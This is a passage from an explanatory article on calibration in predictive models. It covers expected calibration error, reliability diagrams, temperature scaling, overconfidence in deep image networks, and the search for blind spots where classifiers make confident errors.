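# Calibration and blind spots in predictive models

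## What confidence, calibration and blind spots are

In statistics and machine learning, calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its predictions match the share of those predictions that turn out to be correct. If a weather service gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, its forecasts are calibrated at that level. A blind spot is a kind of input on which a model is systematically wrong while its stated probability of being right stays high. The idea of calibration comes from meteorology, where forecasters were tabulating their own reliability by 1920. The study of blind spots is much more recent and developed around classifiers in commercial use. People use a model's stated probability to decide which predictions to accept without checking, so in a blind spot they can accept wrong predictions.

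### From an input to a label and a confidence

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes most text classifiers as having two parts. A parametric model, now usually a neural network, takes the input and assigns each class a probability. A decision rule then picks one class, usually the one with the highest probability.

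Inside a neural network the raw outputs are numbers called logits, one per class, which can take any size and sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own prediction being correct. For example, if the logits for cat, dog and toad are 2.0, 0.5 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of roughly 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, so the model predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.74.

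The softmax guarantees only that the numbers are positive and add up to one, so a confidence of 0.74 need not mean that the model is right 74 per cent of the time. Baan and colleagues point out that most language classifiers are trained by maximum likelihood on a single label per text, which does not specifically reward them for representing uncertainty about their own correctness. Whether confidence matches accuracy has to be checked against labelled data.

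### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, formalised the definition that most later work uses. Write $Y$ for the true class, $\hat Y$ for the predicted class and $\hat P$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is calibrated if, among all its predictions with confidence $c$, a share $c$ is correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a model that labels ten inputs with confidence 0.7 and so should get seven right. If it gets only four right, it is overconfident at that level, because its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

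Models can also be underconfident. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), which describes a system for classifying surface defects in industrial products, reports 223 test predictions with confidence between 0.60 and 0.90. Their confidence averaged about 0.80, but all 223 were correct.

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, never of a single one. A dry day does not make a forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain wrong, since the forecast gave dry weather a 20 per cent chance. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) stress in their survey, *Classifier Calibration*, that only a large and varied set of forecasts can show how well calibrated a forecaster is. Baan and colleagues caution that trust gained from checking calibration on a dataset may not transfer to any one future prediction.

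The definition above covers only the class the model picked. A stricter definition covers the whole list of probabilities. If a model gives a flower a 70 per cent chance of being one species of iris, 10 per cent a second and 20 per cent a third, then among all flowers given exactly those three probabilities, the species should occur in the proportions 70, 10 and 20. Researchers call this multiclass, full or canonical calibration. Class-wise calibration falls between the two in strictness and considers each class separately. Of all inputs given a 10 per cent chance of being a toad, a tenth should be toads, whatever the other probabilities were.

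Pavlovic describes two models that classify the same road scene. Both give the same top probability to "no creature", but they divide the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". A measure that uses only the top probability treats the two outputs as identical, though one might want a self-driving car to act differently on them. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) says more generally that full calibration could be important wherever a less likely outcome would have severe consequences.

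Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, note that full calibration becomes infeasible to achieve or even verify with as few as four or five classes. Hardly any two inputs share the same list of predicted probabilities, so there are almost no matching inputs whose outcomes can be averaged.

Class-wise calibration is easier to check, but in rare cases a model can have it without its top predictions being calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues construct forty predictions that are calibrated for each class taken alone. Twenty of them have a confidence of 0.4, and only seven of those are correct, while top-prediction calibration would require eight.

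"Top-label calibration" has two meanings. Several papers, including the 2025 review, use it to mean calibration of the top prediction. Gupta and Ramdas use it for a stronger condition, that confidence must match accuracy separately for each predicted label. Under their definition, when a model predicts disease D with confidence 0.6, it must be right 60 per cent of the time for disease D, not just on average over all diseases.

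Calibration also differs from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are correct. Pavlovic illustrates this with a set of seven cats, two dogs and one toad. A model that always predicts "cat" with confidence 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on this set, even though its output doesn't depend on the animal. Conversely, a model that labels 95 of 100 animals correctly, always with confidence 0.6, is accurate but badly underconfident.

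### Confident errors and blind spots

A confident error is a wrong prediction made at or above a chosen confidence threshold. Much of the literature calls it an "unknown unknown", a phrase that Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld for *Beat the Machine* (2011). A wrong prediction made with low confidence is a "known unknown", because the low confidence already signals that it may be wrong.

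Researchers choose the threshold, and they have set it low. *Illuminating Blind Spots* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) follows earlier work in using 0.65 for tasks with two classes. The more probable of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5, so 0.65 is not far above the minimum. A perfectly calibrated model would be wrong on about 35% of the predictions it makes with exactly that confidence.

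The same paper gives an example well above the threshold. A sentiment classifier labelled a message from someone "honestly so sad" negative, with confidence 0.98. When the researchers replaced "sad" with "dejected", the classifier labelled the message positive, with confidence 0.94. That is one confident error. If the classifier fails in the same way on many messages that express sadness in less common words, those messages are a blind spot, a kind or region of input on which a model systematically makes confident errors.

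In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) base their search method on the premise that errors of this sort cluster. Errors that come from a bias in the training data tend to fall in particular parts of the feature space, where each input is a point located by its measured properties. Attenberg and colleagues had earlier found support for this in practice, since the errors people identified for them looked more like coherent areas the model had missed than stray outliers.

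A blind spot is a region where a model's accuracy falls but its confidence does not. If an image classifier does badly on photographs taken at night, but its confidence on them drops to match, they are not a blind spot, because anyone who checks the confidence can see that the predictions are unreliable.

Confident errors do more harm than hesitant ones because people use confidence to decide which predictions to check. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a common arrangement with two thresholds, and lists fraud detection, medical image triage and content moderation among its uses. The system automatically accepts cases above the upper threshold and rejects those below the lower one. A person reviews only the cases in between, so no one checks the confident errors.

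How much this matters depends on how many of the errors go to human review. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a system that releases an answer automatically if its confidence score is at least 0.53 and sends the rest to human reviewers. The system automated 62 per cent of the workload at 95 per cent accuracy, and 43 per cent of the answers sent to review were wrong. Per thousand answers, that is about 163 errors in the review queue and 31 among the 620 released without review. Reviewers therefore had the chance to catch about five in six errors, which is a good result for the method.

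Another method in the same paper was worse at meeting its accuracy target. The researchers set its threshold for 97 per cent accuracy, but its automated answers were 94.2 per cent accurate on held-out data, so the error rate among these unchecked answers was nearly double the intended rate.

*RobustDefect-LLM* describes a defect classifier with a very cautious review policy. The policy sent every prediction with confidence below 0.90 to a person, which was 237 of 270 predictions. The model made only two errors, both with confidence under 0.60, and the policy caught both. Because neither error was confident, the test cannot show how well the policy would handle a blind spot.

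Confident errors also tend to stay hidden after the fact. When a bank fails to flag a fraudulent card payment, the customer eventually complains, but in many tasks nobody is there to report the error. Attenberg and colleagues observe that the correct label for a case often remains unknown unless someone pays to find it. The usual ways of choosing which cases to label, they note, pick those where the model is least certain, so almost all of the labelling budget goes to known unknowns.

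In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, Galici, Käser and colleagues (2022) study models that predict which students will succeed in online courses. They warn that a wrong prediction can lead an instructor to leave a struggling student without help. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that blind spots in criminal justice models can lead to inappropriate sentences.

### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

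Testing calibration on real data requires grouping predictions, because confidence varies continuously and a sample rarely contains many predictions at exactly 0.83. The usual method is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins, and compute the average confidence and the accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence for each bin. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

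The idea is over a century old. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck, a forecaster, sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions (53 per cent) when he put the chance of rain between 40 and 49 per cent, so that point would sit somewhat above the diagonal. Most of his other forecasts were also slightly too low.

Guo and colleagues note that a plain reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. A point far from the diagonal may represent half the data or three cases. Many authors therefore print a histogram of the confidences next to the diagram.

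The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number and takes the bin sizes into account. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf is the average confidence of all predictions in the bin. The ECE is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

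Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. It makes 600 with a confidence of 0.95, of which 540 are right, and 400 with a confidence of 0.70, of which 280 are right.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.03 + 0 = 0.03. On the reliability diagram, one point is slightly below the diagonal and one is exactly on it.

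Because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap, the ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If the 600 predictions had a confidence of 0.85 and the same 540 were right, the model would be underconfident, but the ECE would still be 0.03. A single mistake also changes the ECE very little. In the original example, one more error among the 600 would raise it from 0.030 to 0.031. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) raises this as a concern for sensitive uses such as predicting disease, where a wildly incorrect prediction may hardly affect the score.

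How much a confident error affects the ECE depends partly on how the predictions are binned. Pavlovic gives an example with nine predictions of cat, dog or toad, including a dog labelled "toad" with confidence 0.92. With five bins, this error shares a bin with two correct predictions at 0.85 and 0.83, and the ECE for all nine is about 0.10. With ten bins, the error is alone in the top bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.92, and the ECE rises to about 0.18. Nine predictions are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the averaging works the same way in large samples.

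The model that always answers "cat" has an ECE of zero, so Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reading the ECE alongside a score that also rewards telling the classes apart. One such score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes.

### Whether the two ideas are linked

In the example of 1,000 predictions, the model made 60 errors at a confidence of 0.95, twice the 30 expected at that confidence. Those errors could be spread over every kind of input or all be on photographs taken at night. The ECE is 0.03 in both cases because its formula doesn't include the type of input.

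Lippmann and colleagues nevertheless treat the link as straightforward. They write that investigating a model with blind spots means examining a model that is not well calibrated, and they conclude that removing blind spots improves calibration.

An example from Gupta and Ramdas casts doubt on that as a general rule. A model diagnoses two equally large groups of patients and gives every diagnosis a confidence of 0.6. It is right for 20 per cent of the first group and all of the second. Its overall accuracy is therefore 60 per cent and its ECE is zero, although 0.6 is far from its accuracy in either group. (Computed separately for each predicted disease, the error is 0.4.) The same can happen at high confidence. A model that gives 1,000 predictions a confidence of 0.9 and gets exactly 100 wrong is perfectly calibrated, even if all 100 errors are of one kind.

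These cases are constructed, but something milder occurs in trained models. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) shows a model whose reliability diagram lies close to the diagonal across all inputs, even though the model is overconfident by 0.22 on one group of them. The questions for models that people have built and tested are therefore whether a confident error shows that a model is miscalibrated and whether good calibration rules out blind spots.

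## Image networks whose confidence exceeded their accuracy

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. By 2017, networks had become much larger and more accurate, but Guo and colleagues found that the networks' confidence no longer matched their accuracy. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, this finding started the current interest in calibration, and researchers have since proposed about ten new calibration measures a year. The way the networks were trained caused both their confident errors and their poor calibration.

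### An older network and a newer one

Guo and colleagues' best-known comparison uses CIFAR-100, a collection of colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in 100 classes. They trained two networks on 45,000 images, held back 5,000 for validation and tested on 10,000. The older network was a five-layer LeNet, a design from the 1990s, and the newer was a 110-layer ResNet, a design published in 2016. Both are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters.

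The ResNet got 27.8 per cent of the test images wrong, against 44.9 per cent for the LeNet. But its ECE was 0.165, more than three times the LeNet's 0.049. The LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet's was far above it.

These figures give a rough count of excess errors, meaning errors beyond the number implied by the stated confidences. If the ResNet was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.89, which is 0.165 above its accuracy. That confidence implies about 1,130 errors in 10,000 images, but the ResNet made 2,783, so about 1,650 were excess. The LeNet made 4,492 errors, but at most about 485 of them were excess, because its ECE was 0.049.

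The contrast was weaker on CIFAR-10, an easier task with the same kind of image but only ten classes, where the ResNet's ECE was 0.046 and the LeNet's 0.030. Guo and colleagues also tested networks on images of bird species, car models and house numbers, on news articles and film reviews, and on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. The two exceptions, house numbers and Reuters news articles, had an ECE below 0.01, but those networks made errors on only 2 to 3 per cent of the test data, so their confidence could not exceed their accuracy by much.

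### Why training raised confidence

The explanation begins with the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Most classifiers train on log loss, also known as cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. For one input it is

$$-\ln \hat p_y$$

where $\hat p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the true class. The loss reaches zero only when that probability is 1, which the softmax never quite produces. To classify an image correctly, the network only has to give the true class a higher probability than any other. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can therefore still lower its training loss by becoming more confident.

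The simplest way to do that is to enlarge the weights, which makes all the logits larger. In the earlier example of cat, dog and toad, doubling the logits 2.0, 0.5 and 0 raises the confidence in "cat" from 0.74 to 0.94. The log loss then falls from 0.31 to 0.07 if the animal is a cat, but rises from 2.31 to 4.07 if it is a toad. Hardly any errors remain on the training set, so doubling the logits almost always lowers the loss there. But the CIFAR-100 ResNet got more than a quarter of new images wrong, and doubling the logits makes those wrong predictions more confident.

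Guo and colleagues saw the effect in the training curves of a similar ResNet. Partway through training they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and both the test error and the test log loss fell at once. For the rest of the run the network kept getting better at choosing labels, with test error falling from 29 to 27 per cent, but the probabilities it assigned to them got worse and the test log loss rose again.

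Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, or passes through the training data. They tracked the test images it classified correctly and incorrectly separately. After epoch 150, the average test loss rose entirely because of the misclassified images, while the loss on the others kept falling. The predicted probabilities became more concentrated on a single class in both groups, so the network grew steadily more confident in its wrong predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose over the same period.

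Measurements of the weights fit this account. Mukhoti and colleagues compared ordinary training with focal loss, which multiplies the log loss by $(1-\hat p_y)^\gamma$ and so shrinks the loss on images the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. With $\gamma = 2$, an image whose true class has a probability of 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its usual loss. As the ordinary network became miscalibrated, its last-layer weights grew larger than those of the focal-loss networks, which stayed better calibrated. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) also found that log loss produced much larger last-layer weights than the alternative it proposes, and an average confidence close to 1.

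Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether stopping training early would avoid the problem. They kept the version of the ordinary network with the best ECE on validation data, which was better calibrated but had significantly higher test error.

Guo and colleagues also varied the design of the network. Deeper and wider ResNets had a higher ECE, as did networks with batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training by rescaling the signals between layers. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well after accuracy had peaked. Guo and colleagues are careful not to claim that any of these choices causes miscalibration.

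Overfitting, in which a network fits peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere, probably doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. The 2025 review cites a proof by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, a very simple classifier, is overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters.

### Temperature scaling

If training has made the logits too large, one can shrink them afterwards. Temperature scaling does this by dividing every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature:

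$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $\hat q$ is the new confidence. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the network as usual, then leave its weights alone.
2. Run it on labelled data that it did not train on, and store the logits.
3. Find the value of $T$ that gives the lowest average log loss on those data.
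4. Divide the logits of every new input by that $T$ before applying the softmax.

The third step searches for a single number, which took Guo and colleagues about ten iterations and a fraction of a second. They knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to 1958, when the statistician David Cox used the same parameter to test whether two-class probabilities were calibrated.

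Log loss helped to cause the overconfidence, but it can also correct it because step 3 uses images the network has not trained on, some of which it gets wrong. A single parameter is also very unlikely to overfit. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best temperature, the average log loss on the held-out labels equals the average loss expected under the model's own probabilities.

Temperature scaling can fail if the held-out set contains no errors. The log loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and every confidence goes to 1. Mattei and Loureiro think the most likely reason for the lack of errors is that the set was too small, and in that case temperature scaling makes overconfidence worse. They suggest keeping $T$ at 1 or above as one safeguard.

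On most of Guo and colleagues' networks the improvement was large.

| Dataset | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.2% | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.3% | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Bird species | ResNet, 50 layers | 22.5% | 0.092 | 0.019 |

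Temperature scaling does not change test error, so the table needs only one column for it. The method divides all the logits by the same positive number, which leaves the largest logit largest and the predicted label unchanged. The CIFAR-100 ResNet misclassified the same 2,783 images before and after recalibration, although its ECE fell by more than 90%.

Temperature scaling does change the confidence of those wrong predictions. With $T = 2$, the logits 2.0, 0.5 and 0 give "cat" a confidence of 0.54 instead of 0.74. If the animal is really a toad, the prediction is still wrong, but with a threshold of 0.65 it no longer counts as a confident error, and a system that sends doubtful cases to a person would now send this one. If the logits are 10, 2 and 0, the same temperature lowers the confidence only from 0.9996 to 0.98, so a wrong prediction would still count as a confident error.

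When temperature scaling corrects an overconfident network, it lowers confidence in correct predictions as well as wrong ones, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out. It can't treat them differently because it works only from the logits. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a toad produce the same logits, every temperature gives them the same confidence. Temperature scaling can so correct a network that is too confident on average, but it can't single out a blind spot.

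### Other ways to recalibrate

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, is an older method for two-class models. It replaces the logit $z$ with $az + b$ and fits $a$ and $b$ to held-out data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is the special case in which $b$ is zero. A non-zero $b$ shifts the decision threshold, so Platt scaling can change predicted labels.

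Isotonic regression fits a step function from old probabilities to new ones without assuming a formula. Its only condition is that a higher old probability never receives a lower new one. Histogram binning, which is simpler, sorts the held-out predictions into bins and replaces each probability with the actual share of positive cases in its bin.

With more than two classes, Guo and colleagues applied isotonic regression and histogram binning to each class separately and then combined the results, which can change the predicted label. For the 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, histogram binning lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.055 to 0.044 but raised the test error from 22 to 48 per cent. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE to 0.048 and raised the test error only to 23 per cent. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.019 without changing the accuracy.

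More flexible formulas did not help either. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant for each class, which requires 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. Fitted to 5,000 images, it raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method of this linear kind that never changes a predicted label.

All of these methods depend on the labels in the held-out data. According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), they assume that each image has one correct label. When annotators disagree about what an image shows, the methods calibrate the model to the recorded label and discard the disagreement.

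### What one confident error costs

The calibration measures penalize a single confident error very differently. Log loss depends on the probability the model gave to the true class. The two-class Brier score is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The penalties for one wrong prediction by a two-class model are as follows.

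| Confidence in the wrong class | Probability of the true class | Brier penalty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

When a model's confidence in a wrong answer rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the Brier penalty grows by less than a quarter, while the log loss triples. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, but the log loss has no upper limit. A few errors made with extreme confidence can therefore dominate a model's average log loss, though each adds little more to the Brier score than an error at 0.9.

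In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, one more error raised the ECE by only 0.001. With $n$ predictions, one more error changes the ECE by at most $1/n$, however confident the model was in the wrong prediction. In a bin where the model is underconfident, an extra error can lower the ECE, because it brings accuracy closer to confidence.

Maximum calibration error, or MCE, is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one bin. Guo and colleagues describe it as a measure for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. A wrong prediction made with 0.92 confidence gives an MCE of at least 0.92 if it is alone in its bin, but has almost no effect if the bin also contains a thousand correct predictions. Mukhoti and colleagues note that most of a trained network's predictions fall in the highest bins, so a confident error usually shares its bin with many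 correct predictions.

The MCE is also unstable. On film reviews with five grades of sentiment, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.067 to 0.026 but raised the MCE from 0.28 to 0.45. Guo and colleagues attribute such results to the measure's sensitivity to the choice of bins and consider it less suited to small test sets. This test set had 2,210 sentences, so a few unlucky predictions in a sparse bin can determine the MCE.

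### A lower Brier score with worse calibration

The Brier score and log loss are proper losses, which means that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. Each combines calibration error with refinement error, so neither measures calibration alone, although people sometimes read them that way because they are proper. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) sets out this standard split. Calibration error is the part of the loss that the best possible adjustment of the model's probabilities would remove. Refinement error is the part that would remain, and it depends on how well the probabilities separate one outcome from another.

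For the two-class Brier score the split is easy to write down. Group the predictions by confidence, and let $w_m$ be the share of predictions in group $m$, all made with confidence $c_m$, of which a share $a_m$ is correct. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m w_m (c_m - a_m)^2 + \sum_m w_m\, a_m (1 - a_m)$$

The first sum is the calibration error, and the second is the refinement error, which is small when the predictions in each group are almost all right or almost all wrong.

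Model A in the table below is the earlier example with an ECE of 0.03. Model B makes 1,000 predictions, each with confidence 0.99, and gets 930 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 600 at 0.95, 400 at 0.70 | 1,000 at 0.99 |
| Correct | 540 and 280 | 930 |
| Calibration part | 0.0015 | 0.0036 |
| Refinement part | 0.1380 | 0.0651 |
| Brier score | 0.1395 | 0.0687 |
| ECE | 0.030 | 0.060 |
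| Errors at 0.95 or above | 60 | 70 |

Model B has half the Brier score of Model A but twice the ECE. Its Brier score is better because it makes far fewer errors overall, which outweighs its poorer calibration. But it makes more confident errors, 70 against 60, and those are the errors that nobody checks. Someone choosing between the two on the Brier score would still pick Model B.

Before recalibration, Guo and colleagues' ResNet had a lower log loss on CIFAR-100 than their LeNet (1.50 against 1.66), although its ECE was more than three times as high. Temperature scaling lowered the ResNet's log loss to 1.04 and left the LeNet's almost unchanged. Berta and colleagues use the drop in loss after temperature scaling as an estimate of calibration error. By that estimate, calibration error accounted for about 0.45 of the ResNet's original log loss and less than 0.01 of the LeNet's.

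Berta and colleagues also tracked both parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error, while training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The two errors reached their lowest values at different epochs, so the usual practice of keeping the version with the lowest validation loss minimizes neither. They propose choosing the version with the lowest refinement error and then correcting its calibration, which gave a lower test loss in their experiments.

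### How the ECE estimate can mislead

The ECE measures calibration without mixing in refinement, but it is only an estimate, and it depends on how one groups the predictions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes two opposing biases in this estimate.

Grouping predictions into bins makes the estimate of calibration error too low when overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Suppose a bin holds 500 predictions with confidence 0.94, all correct, and 500 with confidence 0.99, of which 30 are wrong instead of the expected five. The bin's average confidence is 0.965 and its accuracy is 0.97, a gap of only 0.005. With a separate bin for each group, the gaps would be 0.06 and 0.05, an average of 0.055.

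Small samples make the estimate of calibration error too high. Even a perfectly calibrated model will often get more or fewer than nine of ten predictions right when its confidence is 0.9. At that confidence, chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.07 with ten predictions in the bin, and about 0.008 with a thousand. Using more bins reduces the cancellation between overconfident and underconfident predictions within each bin, but it also leaves fewer predictions in each, which increases the upward bias from small samples.

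The upward bias is larger for less accurate models, which can reverse a conclusion about which models are better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues compared a family of ResNets with different sizes and training histories after temperature scaling. The ECE varied almost linearly with the error rate, but the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks appeared better or worse calibrated. The researchers recommend considering accuracy and calibration together.

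How the bins are drawn also matters. Guo and colleagues used equal-width bins, which divide the range of confidence into intervals of the same length. With 15 of them, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1 and may hold most of the predictions, so it can produce the kind of cancellation in the example above. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions. They divide the crowded top of the range finely, which helps when the errors of interest are confident ones, and group the sparse lower confidences into wider bins.

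Smooth ECE, a measure from Błasiok and Nakkiran, uses no bins. At each confidence level, it averages the gap between outcome and confidence over all predictions, giving less weight to those further away. It therefore treats predictions at 0.799 and 0.801 almost the same, whereas a bin edge at 0.8 would separate them. Its diagram shows a smooth curve that is thicker where there are more predictions. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) used such a diagram to check an ordinary reliability diagram, and the two mostly agreed.

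Smoothing does not remove the trade-off, because someone still has to choose the smoothing width. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) analyses a related smoothed estimator and shows that its expected sampling error is at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{n\sigma}$, where $n$ is the number of predictions and $\sigma$ is the smoothing width. Halving the width requires twice as much data for the same guarantee. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that the smooth ECE diagram leaves out how well a model distinguishes between cases. It reports that histogram binning and isotonic regression were hard to compare using these diagrams.

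Like binned ECE, smooth ECE ignores the type of input, so it can miss a blind spot. The 2025 review describes an uncommon plot, the grouping diagram, that addresses this problem. It uses the features of the input to split the predictions in each bin into two groups whose accuracies differ as much as possible, and plots both. This requires the feature values as well as the confidences, and not every model makes them available.

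### What later networks changed

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks would become more overconfident as they became more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested this on 180 image models from 16 families and found no such general trend. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, two designs without convolutions. Both remained better calibrated than older designs after temperature scaling.

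Larger models were still slightly worse calibrated within most families, which partly supports Guo and colleagues' observation about size. The amount of training data made little difference. Minderer and colleagues pretrained the same 50-layer ResNet on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its ECE after temperature scaling was between 0.018 and 0.019 each time. They suspect architecture matters most.

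A further test compared a more accurate model with a better calibrated one, in a system that could decline to answer, for a fixed penalty, when its confidence was low. The larger ResNet had an error rate 0.08 lower, and the smaller one had an ECE 0.009 lower. The larger model incurred a lower total penalty at any abstention rate up to 70 per cent. As in the example of Models A and B, a large gain in accuracy can outweigh somewhat poorer calibration. The result depends on the penalties, however, and the better calibrated model could be preferable in an application where a confident error carries an exceptionally high penalty.

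Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested the next generation of networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, which combine heavy pretraining with newer training techniques, and found all three underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2 per cent of images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8 per cent correctly with an ECE of 0.038. As in 2017, the more accurate network was worse calibrated, but this time because its confidence was too low.

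Temperature scaling also worked well on these networks, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. It had beaten every alternative on the image tasks of 2017, but Hekler and colleagues got better results on these networks from a form of isotonic regression designed to preserve accuracy.

ImageNet results may not carry over to other images. On four sets of medical images, including X-rays and photographs of skin, Hekler and colleagues found convolutional networks much better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) also describe current networks as overconfident, underconfident or a mixture of the two, depending on the architecture, and find that changing only the loss can shift a network from one of these patterns to another. Researchers have not agreed on how much miscalibration is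 too much. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues call an ECE below 0.10 acceptable for less critical tasks. Most of the networks Guo and colleagues tested would have met that limit before any recalibration.

An underconfident network makes fewer errors than its confidence implies, but recalibrating it does not correct those errors. ConvNeXt is underconfident, so recalibrating it requires a temperature below 1, which raises the confidence of every prediction, including the 13.8 per cent that are wrong. Some of these errors can then rise above a fixed review threshold.

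## Classifiers trained on one-sided data

A classifier can make confident errors because its training data leave out some of the cases it will be used on. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs from a training set in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. The classifier also receives data on each animal's nose, whiskers and eyes, but colour alone separates them perfectly, so it may learn to rely on colour and ignore the rest. It would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence.

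The same thing happens with other white dogs, so they are a blind spot. Recalibration would probably not remove this blind spot. If the held-out photographs come from the same collection, they contain no white dogs either, and colour predicts the class as well as it did in training. The held-out set then contains no errors that would lead temperature scaling to lower the confidence.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, study inputs that, unlike white dogs, belong to none of a model's classes but closely resemble one of them. A fox would be an example for the cat-and-dog classifier. They report that methods which accept every prediction above a fixed score commonly accept such inputs with high confidence. A stronger encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features, can make the problem worse.

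### A search that learns where the errors are

Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted to find blind spots in a classifier that someone else had built. Their example is COMPAS, a risk assessment tool for criminal sentencing, whose users cannot see its workings or its training data. They assume that the user sees only a label and a confidence for each input, has a set of unlabelled test inputs, and can query an oracle a limited number of times. An oracle is any source of true labels, usually a human expert. They search only predictions of one critical class, where a mistake has serious consequences, and only those with confidence above 0.65.

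The first stage groups these predictions by similarity in features and confidence. Each group has a short description, such as the presence of certain patches in an image. If the classifier treats similar inputs similarly, one confident error in a group makes others in that group more likely.

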